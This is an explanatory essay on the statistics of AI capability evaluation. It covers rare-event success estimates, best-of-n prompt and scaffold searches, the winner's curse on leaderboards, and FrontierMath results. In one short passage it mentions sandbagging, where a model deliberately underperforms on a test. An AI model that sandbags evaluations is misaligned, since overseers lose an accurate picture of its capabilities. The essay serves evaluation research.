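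The milestone method counts only the route that the tester had in mind, but an agent can often reach the goal by another. For example, it can fill in a crossword or fix a program's bugs in a different order. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, so the resulting error is probably larger for open-ended work such as breaking into a network.

The expert method did worse. Its estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the true rates. The factor of 1/2 for the first proposal explains much of this. An agent that chooses correctly at each of ten easy steps gets an estimated success rate of 1/1,024, even if it nearly always completes the task. Under importance sampling, the factor should be the ratio of the model's probability to the probability under the expert's choices, which is close to 1 at an easy step. Both methods underestimate success,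 which is the unsafe direction when the task is dangerous.

Even where the milestones are right, interpreting the results depends on the consequences of a failure. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, so the reported upper limit on the chance of success in a single complete attempt was less than one in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider someone who keeps trying. They calculate that, at 97.5% confidence, the same forty failures are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone.

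If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts and could be as high as 65% after 50. A real intruder who has obtained a password doesn't lose it when the next step fails, so the second case is often the realistic one. Both calculations also rely on two assumptions that the test can't confirm: that the agent does no better in deployment than from the prepared starting points, and that no other route to the goal exists.

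Højmark and colleagues recommend using better methods from the study of rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. This method runs many attempts side by side, copies the promising ones and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weight of each copy so that the final estimate remains unbiased. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to rare outputs such as toxic stories, using partly written answers from the unaltered model. On an agent task, the tester would also have to copy the state of the agent's computer and judge which unfinished attempts look promising.

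### From unwanted behaviour to capability

Jones et al. and Angell et al. studied things a model can do but rarely does. They didn't test their methods on tasks a model may be unable to do, so any conclusion about capability is an inference from how the methods work.

The same mathematics applies to capability. The chance that a prompt gets a model to solve a task is an elicitation probability, so an evaluator could fit the same line to the ten best prompts. Success may be easier to check than harmfulness, because a proof checker or a test suite is often more reliable than a model that judges harmfulness.

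But the line always rises towards 100%. This is plausible for a refusal, because the model already has the information and some wording may get it to answer. A hard task may depend on a fact or skill that the model lacks, in which case no prompt will work. An evaluator who sees a few lucky successes and extends the line would then forecast a capability that doesn't exist. The evaluator could also underestimate the model, if one rare idea in a prompt makes a task easy and no prompt in the test contains it.

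Cost is another obstacle. A model's probability of producing a fixed sentence can be computed in one calculation, but estimating the success rate of an agent that uses tools takes many complete runs. One of AISI's hacking runs with 50 million tokens costs around $10, so 100 runs for each of 1,000 prompts would cost about $1 million for a single task.

Importance sampling needs an altered model that succeeds often. A fairly small change can weaken a model's refusals, but nobody knows of a similar change that makes a model good at mathematics it can't do. A tester could instead add a hint to the prompt, then correct for its effect by comparing how likely the model is to write the same solution with and without the hint. This might work for short answers, but over a long solution the ratios between these probabilities would probably become too unstable, as they do when the altered model differs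 too much from the original.

The distinction between behaviour and capability no longer holds if a model deliberately underperforms on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. Its failures are more like refusals, because the model has the ability but rarely shows it. Methods designed for unwanted behaviour should then suit a capability test much better.

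## How far is the best prompt or scaffold found from the best that exists?

An evaluator who has tried 50 prompts knows the best score among them. How much higher an untried prompt might score depends partly on where the 50 came from. The evaluator can use the statistics of maxima to draw some firm conclusions if the prompts were random draws from a fixed source, but very few if each prompt was an attempt to improve on the last.

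### The expected best of n random trials

Machine-learning researchers first met this problem with hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that they choose before training a model. In random search, a program draws each combination of settings independently, trains a model with it and keeps the best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of trials, instead of only the best score at the end. If the N recorded scores are v₁ to v_N, from lowest to highest, their estimate is

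expected best of n ≈ Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

This applies the F(x)ⁿ rule, treating the recorded scores as the population. The resulting curve can change which model looks better. In one comparison of two text classifiers, with 50 trials each, the simpler classifier had the higher expected score for budgets under ten trials, and the more complex one did for larger budgets.

The estimate is slightly too low because the formula can draw the same trial twice. If five prompts score 40%, 42%, 45%, 47% and 56%, the formula gives 49.0% for the best of two, but the average of the higher score in each of the ten pairs of different prompts is 49.7%. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimator is biased and derives an unbiased one, which averages over groups of trials as the unbiased estimator of pass@k does.

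Neither estimate can exceed the best recorded score, so both curves flatten as n grows, even if much better settings exist. Readers can easily mistake this flattening for a limit on performance. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than the number of trials they ran. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the recorded scores, has the same limitation, because no resample contains a score above the recorded best. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) found that the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time towards the end of the curve.

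### What random trials can rule out

Random trials support one useful statement whatever the shape of the distribution. If a share q of the population scores higher than some level, all n trials miss that share with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the share of configurations that beat the best one found:

| Random trials | Share that could still be better (95% confidence) |
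|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The table gives an upper limit on the share of configurations that are better than the best one found, but not on how much better they are. After 1,000 prompts, the remaining 0.3% could beat the best one by one point or by thirty.

Lourie and colleagues extend this reasoning to every recorded score, which gives confidence bands for the whole curve. They need about 6.25 × k trials to put an upper limit, with 80% confidence, on the typical best score from k trials. That means 50 trials for the best of eight and 625 for the best of 100.

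Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the tail. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) derive one from geometry in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*. Close to the best settings, the score usually falls with the square of the distance from them, so settings that score within δ of the best lie in a region whose width grows as √δ. If d settings matter, the region's volume grows as δ^(d/2), and so does the share of random trials that land in it. This is a Weibull-type tail with shape parameter −2/d, and the gap between the best score found after n trials and the best possible score shrinks roughly as n^(−2/d). Halving the gap takes twice as many trials when two settings matter and eight times as many when six do.

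This formula, adjusted for random noise in training, closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of runs in three experiments of 1,024 training runs each, on a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. Confidence bands based on 48 runs extended past 48 trials, while bands that assume nothing about the tail became useless after eight. The method can also give a confidence interval for the best possible score, which an evaluator of prompts would want.

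But the formula relies on small changes in a setting, such as the learning rate, producing small changes in the model. Adding one sentence to a prompt can be enough to make a model use a tool it hadn't been using. Nobody seems to have tested the formula on prompts.

### How scores vary across prompts

*State of What Art?* (2024) reports that rephrasing an instruction can drastically change a model's score and its rank among other models. Some newer results show less variation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts of increasing detail. The median model's overall score varied by 3.4 points between prompts, while the best and worst models were 24.2 points apart. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also found recent reasoning models much less sensitive to paraphrasing than older work suggests, though its questions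 didn't test capability.

Even when three prompts score close together, a much better one may exist. The range of three draws from a normal distribution averages 1.69 standard deviations, so a range of 3.4 points suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. The expected best of 1,000 such prompts would then be about 6.5 points above the mean.

However, real distributions may not be normal. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. For one model and task, the scores across prompts had two peaks, and the published score was at the higher-scoring peak, which contained fewer prompts. A tester whose first ten prompts all came from the lower-scoring peak would have had no reason to expect the other. In other cases, the published score was near the bottom of the distribution.

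The best prompt for one model may also be a poor guide to the best prompt for another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which trains models on differently worded templates, found that the best single template was the same across models for only about 30% of datasets.

The best configuration may combine many prompts rather than use one. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) used 58 prompts to get numerical ratings from six models. For several of the models, the average rating over all 58 prompts agreed better with the reference scores than the ratings from any single prompt.

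Some benchmarks already report each model's highest score across prompts. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, gives it alongside the average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes a more generous measure, which counts a question as solved if the model answers any paraphrase of it correctly. The highest score and the any-paraphrase measure both rise with the number of prompts, so neither means much unless that number is also reported.

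### When each prompt builds on the last

Suppose an engineer rewrites a prompt four times after reading its failures, and the five versions score 40%, 44%, 48%, 52% and 56%. If we treat these scores as random draws, the expected best of two is 52%, but the engineer's first two versions reached only 44%. The curve of expected best scores also flattens at 56%, although the steady gains suggest that a sixth version might do better.

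An evaluator can restore independence by treating a whole search as one draw and repeating it from different random starts, but this takes many model calls. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) reports three runs of GEPA, an evolutionary prompt optimiser, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. Each run used 16,700 model calls, and the final scores were 57%, 41% and 40%. From three runs, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 63% of possible GEPA runs would beat the best of them.

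Repeated runs also show only what that one optimiser can find. On HotpotQA, GEPA reached 40% with 600 calls, 53% with 2,400 and 57% with 16,700. A different method reached 64% with the same number of calls, although GEPA's slowing gains had made its search look close to its limit.

### Counting the instructions a search has missed

That method breaks prompts into short instructions, called units, that change how the model behaves, such as "no filler words". Spangher and colleagues collect candidate units from web pages, a language model's suggestions, and the edits GEPA made during its runs. They measure how much each unit improves a starting prompt, then add the helpful ones in order of gain and keep the highest-scoring combination. They also try removing each unit and adding some they had skipped.

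To estimate how many units they have missed, they use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count species. If most units in a new batch have turned up before, few remain to be found. If most are new, there are probably many more. The estimate needs only f₁, the number of units seen exactly once, and f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

unseen units ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

If 20 units have been seen once (f₁) and 10 have been seen twice (f₂), the estimate is 20²/(2 × 10), or 20 unseen units. If the evaluator has found 50 different units, the estimated total is 70. The paper's main text gives f₁²/(2f₂) as the total, but a footnote correctly adds the units already seen. The footnote also uses a version that corrects for bias in small samples, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives about 17 unseen units here.

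The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If each unit turns up λ times on average, with a different λ for each unit, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the expected number of unseen units is the sum of e^(−λ) over all units. The expected number seen once is the sum of λe^(−λ), and the expected number seen twice is the sum of λ²e^(−λ)/2. By the inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the first sum times twice the third. The number of unseen units is therefore at least f₁²/(2f₂), apart from sampling noise, and equals it only if every unit is equally easy to find. Because real units differ, the estimate tends to be too low.

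The estimate is also unstable. For HotpotQA, Spangher and colleagues estimated a total of 337 units when the small model Qwen3-8B suggested them, and 1,061 when a frontier model did. The first estimate ranged from 159 to 498 when they left out one batch at a time. The estimate also depends on when two differently worded instructions count as the same unit. With a strict definition, nearly every unit was new and the supply seemed unlimited.

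### From missing units to a missing score

The last step is to estimate how much the unseen units would add to the score. Spangher and colleagues fit a curve, such as a − b·k^(−c), to the score after k units and extend it to the estimated total number of units. To test the curve, they fitted it to the early part of each search and predicted the rest. The median error was about 2 percentage points for predictions up to eight units ahead and 3 points for those further ahead. The paper's introduction gives an error of about 5%, which may be the same result expressed relative to the score.

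These tests cover a much shorter distance than the forecast does. The HotpotQA search had a pool of 68 units, so reaching a total of 337 would take about 270 more. Later scores in the same search also exceeded the fitted ceiling 27% of the time, but a ceiling with 95% confidence should be exceeded only 5% of the time.

Requiring the ceiling to be at least the best score so far largely fixed this within the range that could be tested. But on five of the six benchmarks, the corrected ceiling exactly equaled the best score the search had found, so the hundreds of unseen units added nothing to the estimate. There is some evidence that this ceiling is too low. On HotpotQA, units found only once improved the starting prompt by 2.7 points on average, while those found at least three times improved it by 0.4. Rare units helped more on four of the five benchmarks where this comparison was made.

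They also tried extreme value theory, fitting a Pareto model to the largest gains from single units. The fit failed because, on every benchmark, it put the upper limit exactly at the largest value observed. Maximum-likelihood fits of a bounded tail can fail this way when there are few data points. The method therefore cannot rule out a single undiscovered instruction that raises the score a great deal.

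The prompts themselves did well. All the scores below are for Qwen3-8B, and GEPA had at least as many model calls as the new method:

| Benchmark | GEPA | Search over units | Gain in points before rounding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56.7% | 64.3% | 7.7 (4.5 to 10.9) |
| HoVer | 49.7% | 56.7% | 7.1 (4.3 to 9.9) |
| PUPA | 63.8% | 68.5% | 4.7 (1.8 to 7.6) |
| AIME | 32.3% | 35.7% | 3.5 (1.1 to 6.1) |
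| IFBench | 41.7% | 44.2% | 2.5 (−0.3 to 5.3) |
| LiveBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.6 (−1.0 to 4.3) |

Spangher and colleagues describe the gain over other optimisers as up to 14%. This appears to be relative to GEPA's score, since 7.1 points is 14% of 49.7. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between searches. Two further searches on HoVer beat GEPA by only about half as much. On LiveBench, none of the units passed a final check, so that row compares two of GEPA's own prompts.

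These gains are better evidence about the missing score than the fitted ceilings are. They show that prompts at least 7 points better than GEPA's existed on two benchmarks, for one small model. The ceilings apply only to what the chosen sources of units can supply, which excludes anything that doesn't split into separate instructions, such as a prompt's tone.

### Why scaffolds are harder

A tester can easily generate thousands of prompts, but a scaffold is software that someone has to write, so a benchmark may have only five serious ones. Even if those five were drawn at random from all possible scaffolds, up to 45% of the others could be better than the best of them.

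Developers copy what works, so their scaffolds are not random draws. Suppose a tester lists the ideas in each scaffold, such as a log of past moves or a tool for running code, and uses capture–recapture to estimate how many ideas remain undiscovered. If every developer has borrowed the same ideas, none appears just once and the estimate is zero, even though developers may not have looked for others.

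A better approach can also be unlike anything the tester has sampled. No prompt could have closed the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the standard scaffold threw away the model's reasoning. A tester who extrapolated from a thousand prompts in that scaffold would have estimated the best score possible with that scaffold, which was much lower than the best the model could do.

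Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, face the same difficulty with simulations of crowds, some of which use language models to decide where people go. They define a model's capacity only relative to a stated architecture and range of settings. When the best result falls short, they look for signs that the architecture is at fault. The best settings may be at the edge of the allowed range, the error may barely change across settings, or the simulated people may lack an action that the real crowd took. They treat these signs only as clues.

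The same checks would help someone testing an AI agent. If hundreds of prompts leave the score almost unchanged and the logs show the agent losing track of its earlier work, the tester should give the agent a better memory before writing more prompts. But there is no statistical basis for estimating how much a scaffold nobody has thought of would add to the score.

### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

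If a prompt may contain anything, the best prompt for a test with fixed answers is a list of those answers, which scores 100%. Spangher and colleagues therefore consider a limit over all possible prompts meaningless. An optimiser that uses a model's mistakes to revise a prompt can make it more like such a list by adding facts needed only for the tasks it was tuned on. Scoring the finished prompt on different tasks removes this advantage, along with the luck that inflates the highest of many noisy scores.

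Spangher and colleagues choose units on one set of tasks, check on a second that the new prompt beats the starting one, and report results on a third. On HotpotQA, the best combination scored 70% on the tasks used to choose it, while the final prompt scored 64% on the test tasks. On IFBench, the figures were 89% and 44%. Differences between the sets and the scoring sessions may explain part of these gaps, but a tester who reported 89% for IFBench would have greatly overestimated performance on new tasks.

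Splitting the tasks makes the score less precise. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for the whole set and 5 for each half. A tester with few tasks can tune on each half in turn, score on the other half and average the two results. This average measures how well the tuning procedure works rather than the quality of any one prompt.

A score on new tasks can also understate what an attacker could do to a single target. Someone trying to break into one network can adjust the prompt and scaffold after every failure, and doesn't need them to work anywhere else. To measure this, a tester can let the search adapt to each task during the scored attempt, as long as it gets only the feedback the attacker would get.

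## What do many models together solve, and how much of that is luck?

Someone who needs a task solved only once can also try a different model. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, its benchmark of original mathematics problems. In October 2025, it counted how many of the problems at least one of the models it had tested could solve. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) covers the 290 private problems in the three easiest of the benchmark's four tiers. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so guesses are hardly ever right.

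### One model, then every model

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times at medium reasoning effort, with ten times its usual token budget. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers.

| Runs | GPT-5: solved at least once | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent: solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
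| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

GPT-5's gain shrinks by about a point each time the number of runs doubles. If this continued, 64 runs would add another 0.5 points and further runs nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. To check this, it randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed.

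Epoch AI concludes that there is no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 could solve with 100 more attempts. That seems right, but the sample of ten problems is small. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with GPT-5 solving about 30 problems (a tenth of the benchmark) out of the 125 that no model had solved. Epoch AI also notes that if GPT-5 gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

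Across all 127 of Epoch AI's runs, models solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once. To estimate where this figure would stop rising, Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no growth curve for the other models, so it assumed that they had 6 points left to gain, as ChatGPT Agent did. This brings the total to 70%, which Epoch AI calls guesswork.

The guess depends a lot on how the gains shrink. ChatGPT Agent's gains fit a constant ratio, with each gain about 83% of the previous one, about as well as they fit a constant difference. The ratio would be constant if the failure rate fell towards a floor as a power of the number of attempts. In that case ChatGPT Agent has about 20 points left rather than 6, and GPT-5 has 4. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, the total comes to about 100%, so there would be no cap. Those assumptions are generous,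 because they treat every future gain as a problem that no other model would solve. Still, four doublings of one system's attempts are too little data to distinguish a cap of 70% from a much higher one.

Epoch AI also assumed that at most 10% of the problems contained errors, which would leave 20% that the models could not solve. Digital Applied (2026) reports that an Epoch AI audit in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the original problems. At that rate, about 122 of these 290 problems would be faulty, nearly as many as the 125 that no run had solved. Some faulty problems were probably among those solved, since not every error changes the answer. Even so, errors in the answer key may explain a good part of the models' apparent limit. By the time of the audit, Claude Fable 5 was scoring about 88% on the corrected version of the hardest tier.

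### How much the models overlap

Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems had a solution in at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved one problem that no other group solved. The 52 runs of assorted models from Epoch AI's public results solved seven such problems, and ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14.

The two strongest groups solved mostly the same problems. ChatGPT Agent solved 142 and GPT-5 solved 134. If their successes were unrelated, together they would have solved about 73% of the benchmark, but they solved 152 problems, or 52%. Adding 32 runs of GPT-5 to 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent gained ten problems.

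Capture–recapture gives too low an estimate here because both systems solve the same easy problems. One system solved 142 problems, the other solved 134, and 124 of these were the same. From these counts, the simplest version of the method estimates that 142 × 134/124, or about 153, problems are solvable, which is fewer than the 165 the whole pool had already solved.

Web access probably explains ChatGPT Agent's 14 extra problems. It was the only system in the pool that could search, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results. This is an inference, because Epoch AI had not tested the same model without search. If it is right, one new tool added more solved problems than dozens of runs of other models did, and a tester with a limited budget should vary the tools before adding more models of the same kind.

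Models may solve the same problems because those problems are easy. Matching wrong answers are better evidence that models work alike, since there are many ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement is higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so pooling the best models may add less variety than pooling weaker ones.

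*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about as often.

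Variety among models helps more on other measures. In *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well 71 open models predict text, and scored each combination by its best member's result on each text. When they extrapolated to unlimited model size, pairs from the same family levelled off at about the same prediction error as single models, while pairs from different families levelled off about 8% lower. Predicting ordinary text draws on what a model has read, which differs between developers. Those differences may matter less for a hard mathematics problem.

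On FrontierMath's hardest tier, pooling results across models added little. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems each and eight between them, while all models together had solved nine. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of these problems, but that access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5 Pro's eight successes, since five were among the 20 that Epoch AI withholds.

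### The winner's curse

One success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem if the answer key is right and a guess would be very unlikely to succeed. But the highest of several measured success rates is usually partly due to luck.

Suppose 21 models each have a true success rate of 50% on some task, and a tester runs each model ten times. The luckiest model succeeds 7.9 times on average, for a score of about 79%, although choosing it gains nothing because all the models are equally good. This average is the sum of 1 − F(x)²¹ for x from 0 to 9, where F(x) is the chance that one model gets at most x successes.

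For L equally good models with G runs each, the overstatement is roughly

bias ≈ σ √(2 ln L / G)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result, 0.5 in this example. More models increase the bias, though slowly, and more runs reduce it. Four times as many runs halve it. As with prompts, the rule overestimates: it gives 39 points here, and the exact answer is 29. With 100 runs per model, the expected top score falls to about 59%.

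The bias disappears on tasks that every model always solves or always fails, since σ is then zero. It is also small where one model is far ahead of the rest. The 21-model example is close to the worst case, with every model tied and every result a coin toss.

### The Capability Frontier

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real gains from luck when a user can choose among many models. They ran each of 21 models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks test programming, and the others cover areas such as medicine, reasoning and factual accuracy.

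They estimated two kinds of oracle selection. An ideal router sends each question to the model with the highest true success rate on that question. A perfect judge picks a correct answer from the finished answers whenever there is one.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| Ideal router | 88.8% | 54% |
| Perfect judge, one answer from each model | 91.7% | 66% |
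| Perfect judge, ten answers from each model | 95.2% | 82% |

The router's figure needs correcting for the winner's curse, because the simple calculation takes the highest of 21 noisy success rates on every question. Fowler and colleagues developed two corrections. One recalculates the router's accuracy using different numbers of runs, fits a curve to the decline in accuracy as runs increase, and extends that curve to an unlimited number of runs. In their simulations, the bias eventually fell as G^(−λ), where G is the number of runs and λ was 0.5 for independent models and between 0.25 and 0.75 for correlated ones. This pattern appeared only after about 50 runs, so with ten they had to fit a more flexible curve.

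The other correction is a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. It estimates success rates from all the results together, so one lucky streak counts for less. The router's accuracy is then calculated by taking the highest estimated success rate on each question and averaging across questions. Both corrections rely on assumptions that ten runs can't fully test. Fowler and colleagues checked the corrections against each other and on simulated data.

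The overstatement was small. The paper's text gives an average of 1.2%, but the averages in its table, 89.4% before correction and 88.8% after, differ by 0.6 points. Nearly half of that difference comes from one programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, where the correction lowered the router's score from 53.6% to 49.1%. Luck had little effect because the models mostly either succeeded or failed consistently on a given question. So most of the router's 6-point advantage over the best single model comes from different models being reliably better at different questions.

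The percentages make the gains look larger than they are. The 54% is an average of 16 separate reductions, so benchmarks with hardly any errors left count as much as the others. On the Python part of HumanEval-X, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench, a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% counts as 14%. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. With the perfect judge and ten answers per model, it fell by 73%.

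The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is wrong by the paper's own numbers, because the 82% refers to errors rather than performance. The best single models reach 82.4% accuracy and the perfect judge reaches 95.2%, so ordinary testing misses about 13% of the performance.

The abstract also describes the comparison as cost-matched. This can't apply to the 82%, because generating ten answers from each of 21 models cost an average of $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. Fowler and colleagues expect cheaper methods, such as stopping at the first correct answer, to achieve the same accuracy. Their calculation also assumes a free judge that never makes mistakes, and a real judge can fall well short of that.

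With 210 answers per question, lucky guesses and faulty grading can also raise the score. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the perfect judge scores 100% with one answer from each model, but it would score 99.8% with answers from 21 random guessers. Guessing can't explain the rise on Terminal-Bench from 40.8% to 74.2%, because those tasks require working commands, but a test that occasionally accepts a bad solution could explain some of it.

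All the authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that works on model routing, so they have a commercial interest in showing that routing helps a lot. Their tables are detailed enough to check, and support the more modest claim that the ideal router would answer about 6 more questions in every 100 than the best single model. A real router would gain less because it has to predict which model will do best.

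### Correcting the leader of a leaderboard

Luck also inflates the top score on a leaderboard, where entries are compared by their average over a whole benchmark. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this inflation on 14 leaderboards. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, had 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold, tested on 500 software issues.

Their method imitates the selection on a smaller scale. It draws 268 issues at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all the entries again on that sample. The new leader usually scores higher on the sample than on the full set, since it leads partly because of which issues were drawn. The method averages this excess over 5,000 samples and multiplies the average by √(268/500), because the full set is less noisy. Each sample keeps all the entries' results on an issue together, so the method accounts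 for the same issues being hard for every entry.

Samples of 500 would be more usual, but if two entries are truly tied and one leads by a point by chance, that point counts largely as a real difference in a full-sized sample. Smaller samples have more noise relative to the lead, so the result is closer to that of a true tie.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Entries | Leader's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
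| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% |

The corrections range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed one point on seven of the 14 leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for the lead, and the 0.9-point correction is an average over first and second place. This correction is much smaller than the roughly 5 points luck would add if all 173 entries were equally good and independent. Most entries are too far behind to win by luck, and those near the top tend to solve the same issues.

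Even 0.9 points matters for claims of a new record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also estimated the range of ranks each entry could plausibly hold, and found 13 entries that the benchmark can't clearly separate from the leaders.

They tested the correction by choosing the leader on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The leader's average overstatement across the 14 leaderboards fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. They then simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, and compared four corrections:

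| Correction | Average overstatement of the leader | Typical size of the error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Smaller samples (Xu and colleagues' method) | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Full-sized samples | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinking all scores towards a common distribution | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Splitting the tasks in half, repeatedly | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Splitting the tasks removes nearly all the bias, but the resulting estimate varies more from one benchmark to the next. None of the methods reduces the typical error below 1.5 points, because most of it is sampling noise, which no correction can remove. More tasks would help, and Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like this one needs about 2,500 to bring the expected overstatement down to half a point.

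The correction can also subtract too much when the leader is clearly better than everyone else. In a simulation of two models 10 points apart, the true overstatement was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. This matters in tests for dangerous capabilities, because subtracting too much makes a model look safer than it is. The method also treats each entry's recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for the luck of a single run.

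### Scores that nobody publishes

A correction based on the visible entries can't account for attempts that a developer has kept private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, which uses a statistical model to rate models from users' votes between two anonymous answers. Some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

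The researchers measured the effect of luck by entering the same small model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlap and that the difference is normal noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its highest rating benefits from that noise. If these are 95% confidence intervals, publishing the better of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 22.

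Picking the best of several versions gains more when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. That gap is about twice what noise would typically produce, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. The paper also simulates picking the best of several versions, but it reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In both cases part of the gain is real, because the developer ends up with a version that voters like better.

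A user benefits only if the developer releases the version that won. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the Llama 4 model at the top of the leaderboard was different from the one Meta released to the public.

Singh, the other first author and most of their co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, or at its research lab, and they disclose this. Arena denies favouring large companies and says any developer may submit as many private versions as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result, including those for private versions, and to limit each developer to about three such versions at a time. Publishing every result would let readers count the attempts behind a top score, and they need that number to correct the score for luck.

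## Does a ceiling estimated today hold for later models?

By October 2025, the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved nine of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra alone scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A good estimate of what the 2025 models could do with more attempts would not have predicted that score.

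### FrontierMath after October 2025

| Date | Best single score on Tier 4 | Problems solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (launch) | About 5% | 3 |
| October 2025 | 13% | 9 of 48 |
| September 2026 (corrected version) | 97.6% | All |

The last row comes partly from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved the one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own. When Epoch AI launched the tier, it suggested that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades.

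The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of which are public, so a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems. It also reports the best score at any reasoning effort, and choosing the best of several scores could add a problem or so by luck. Neither fact explains much of the rise, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% without that access.

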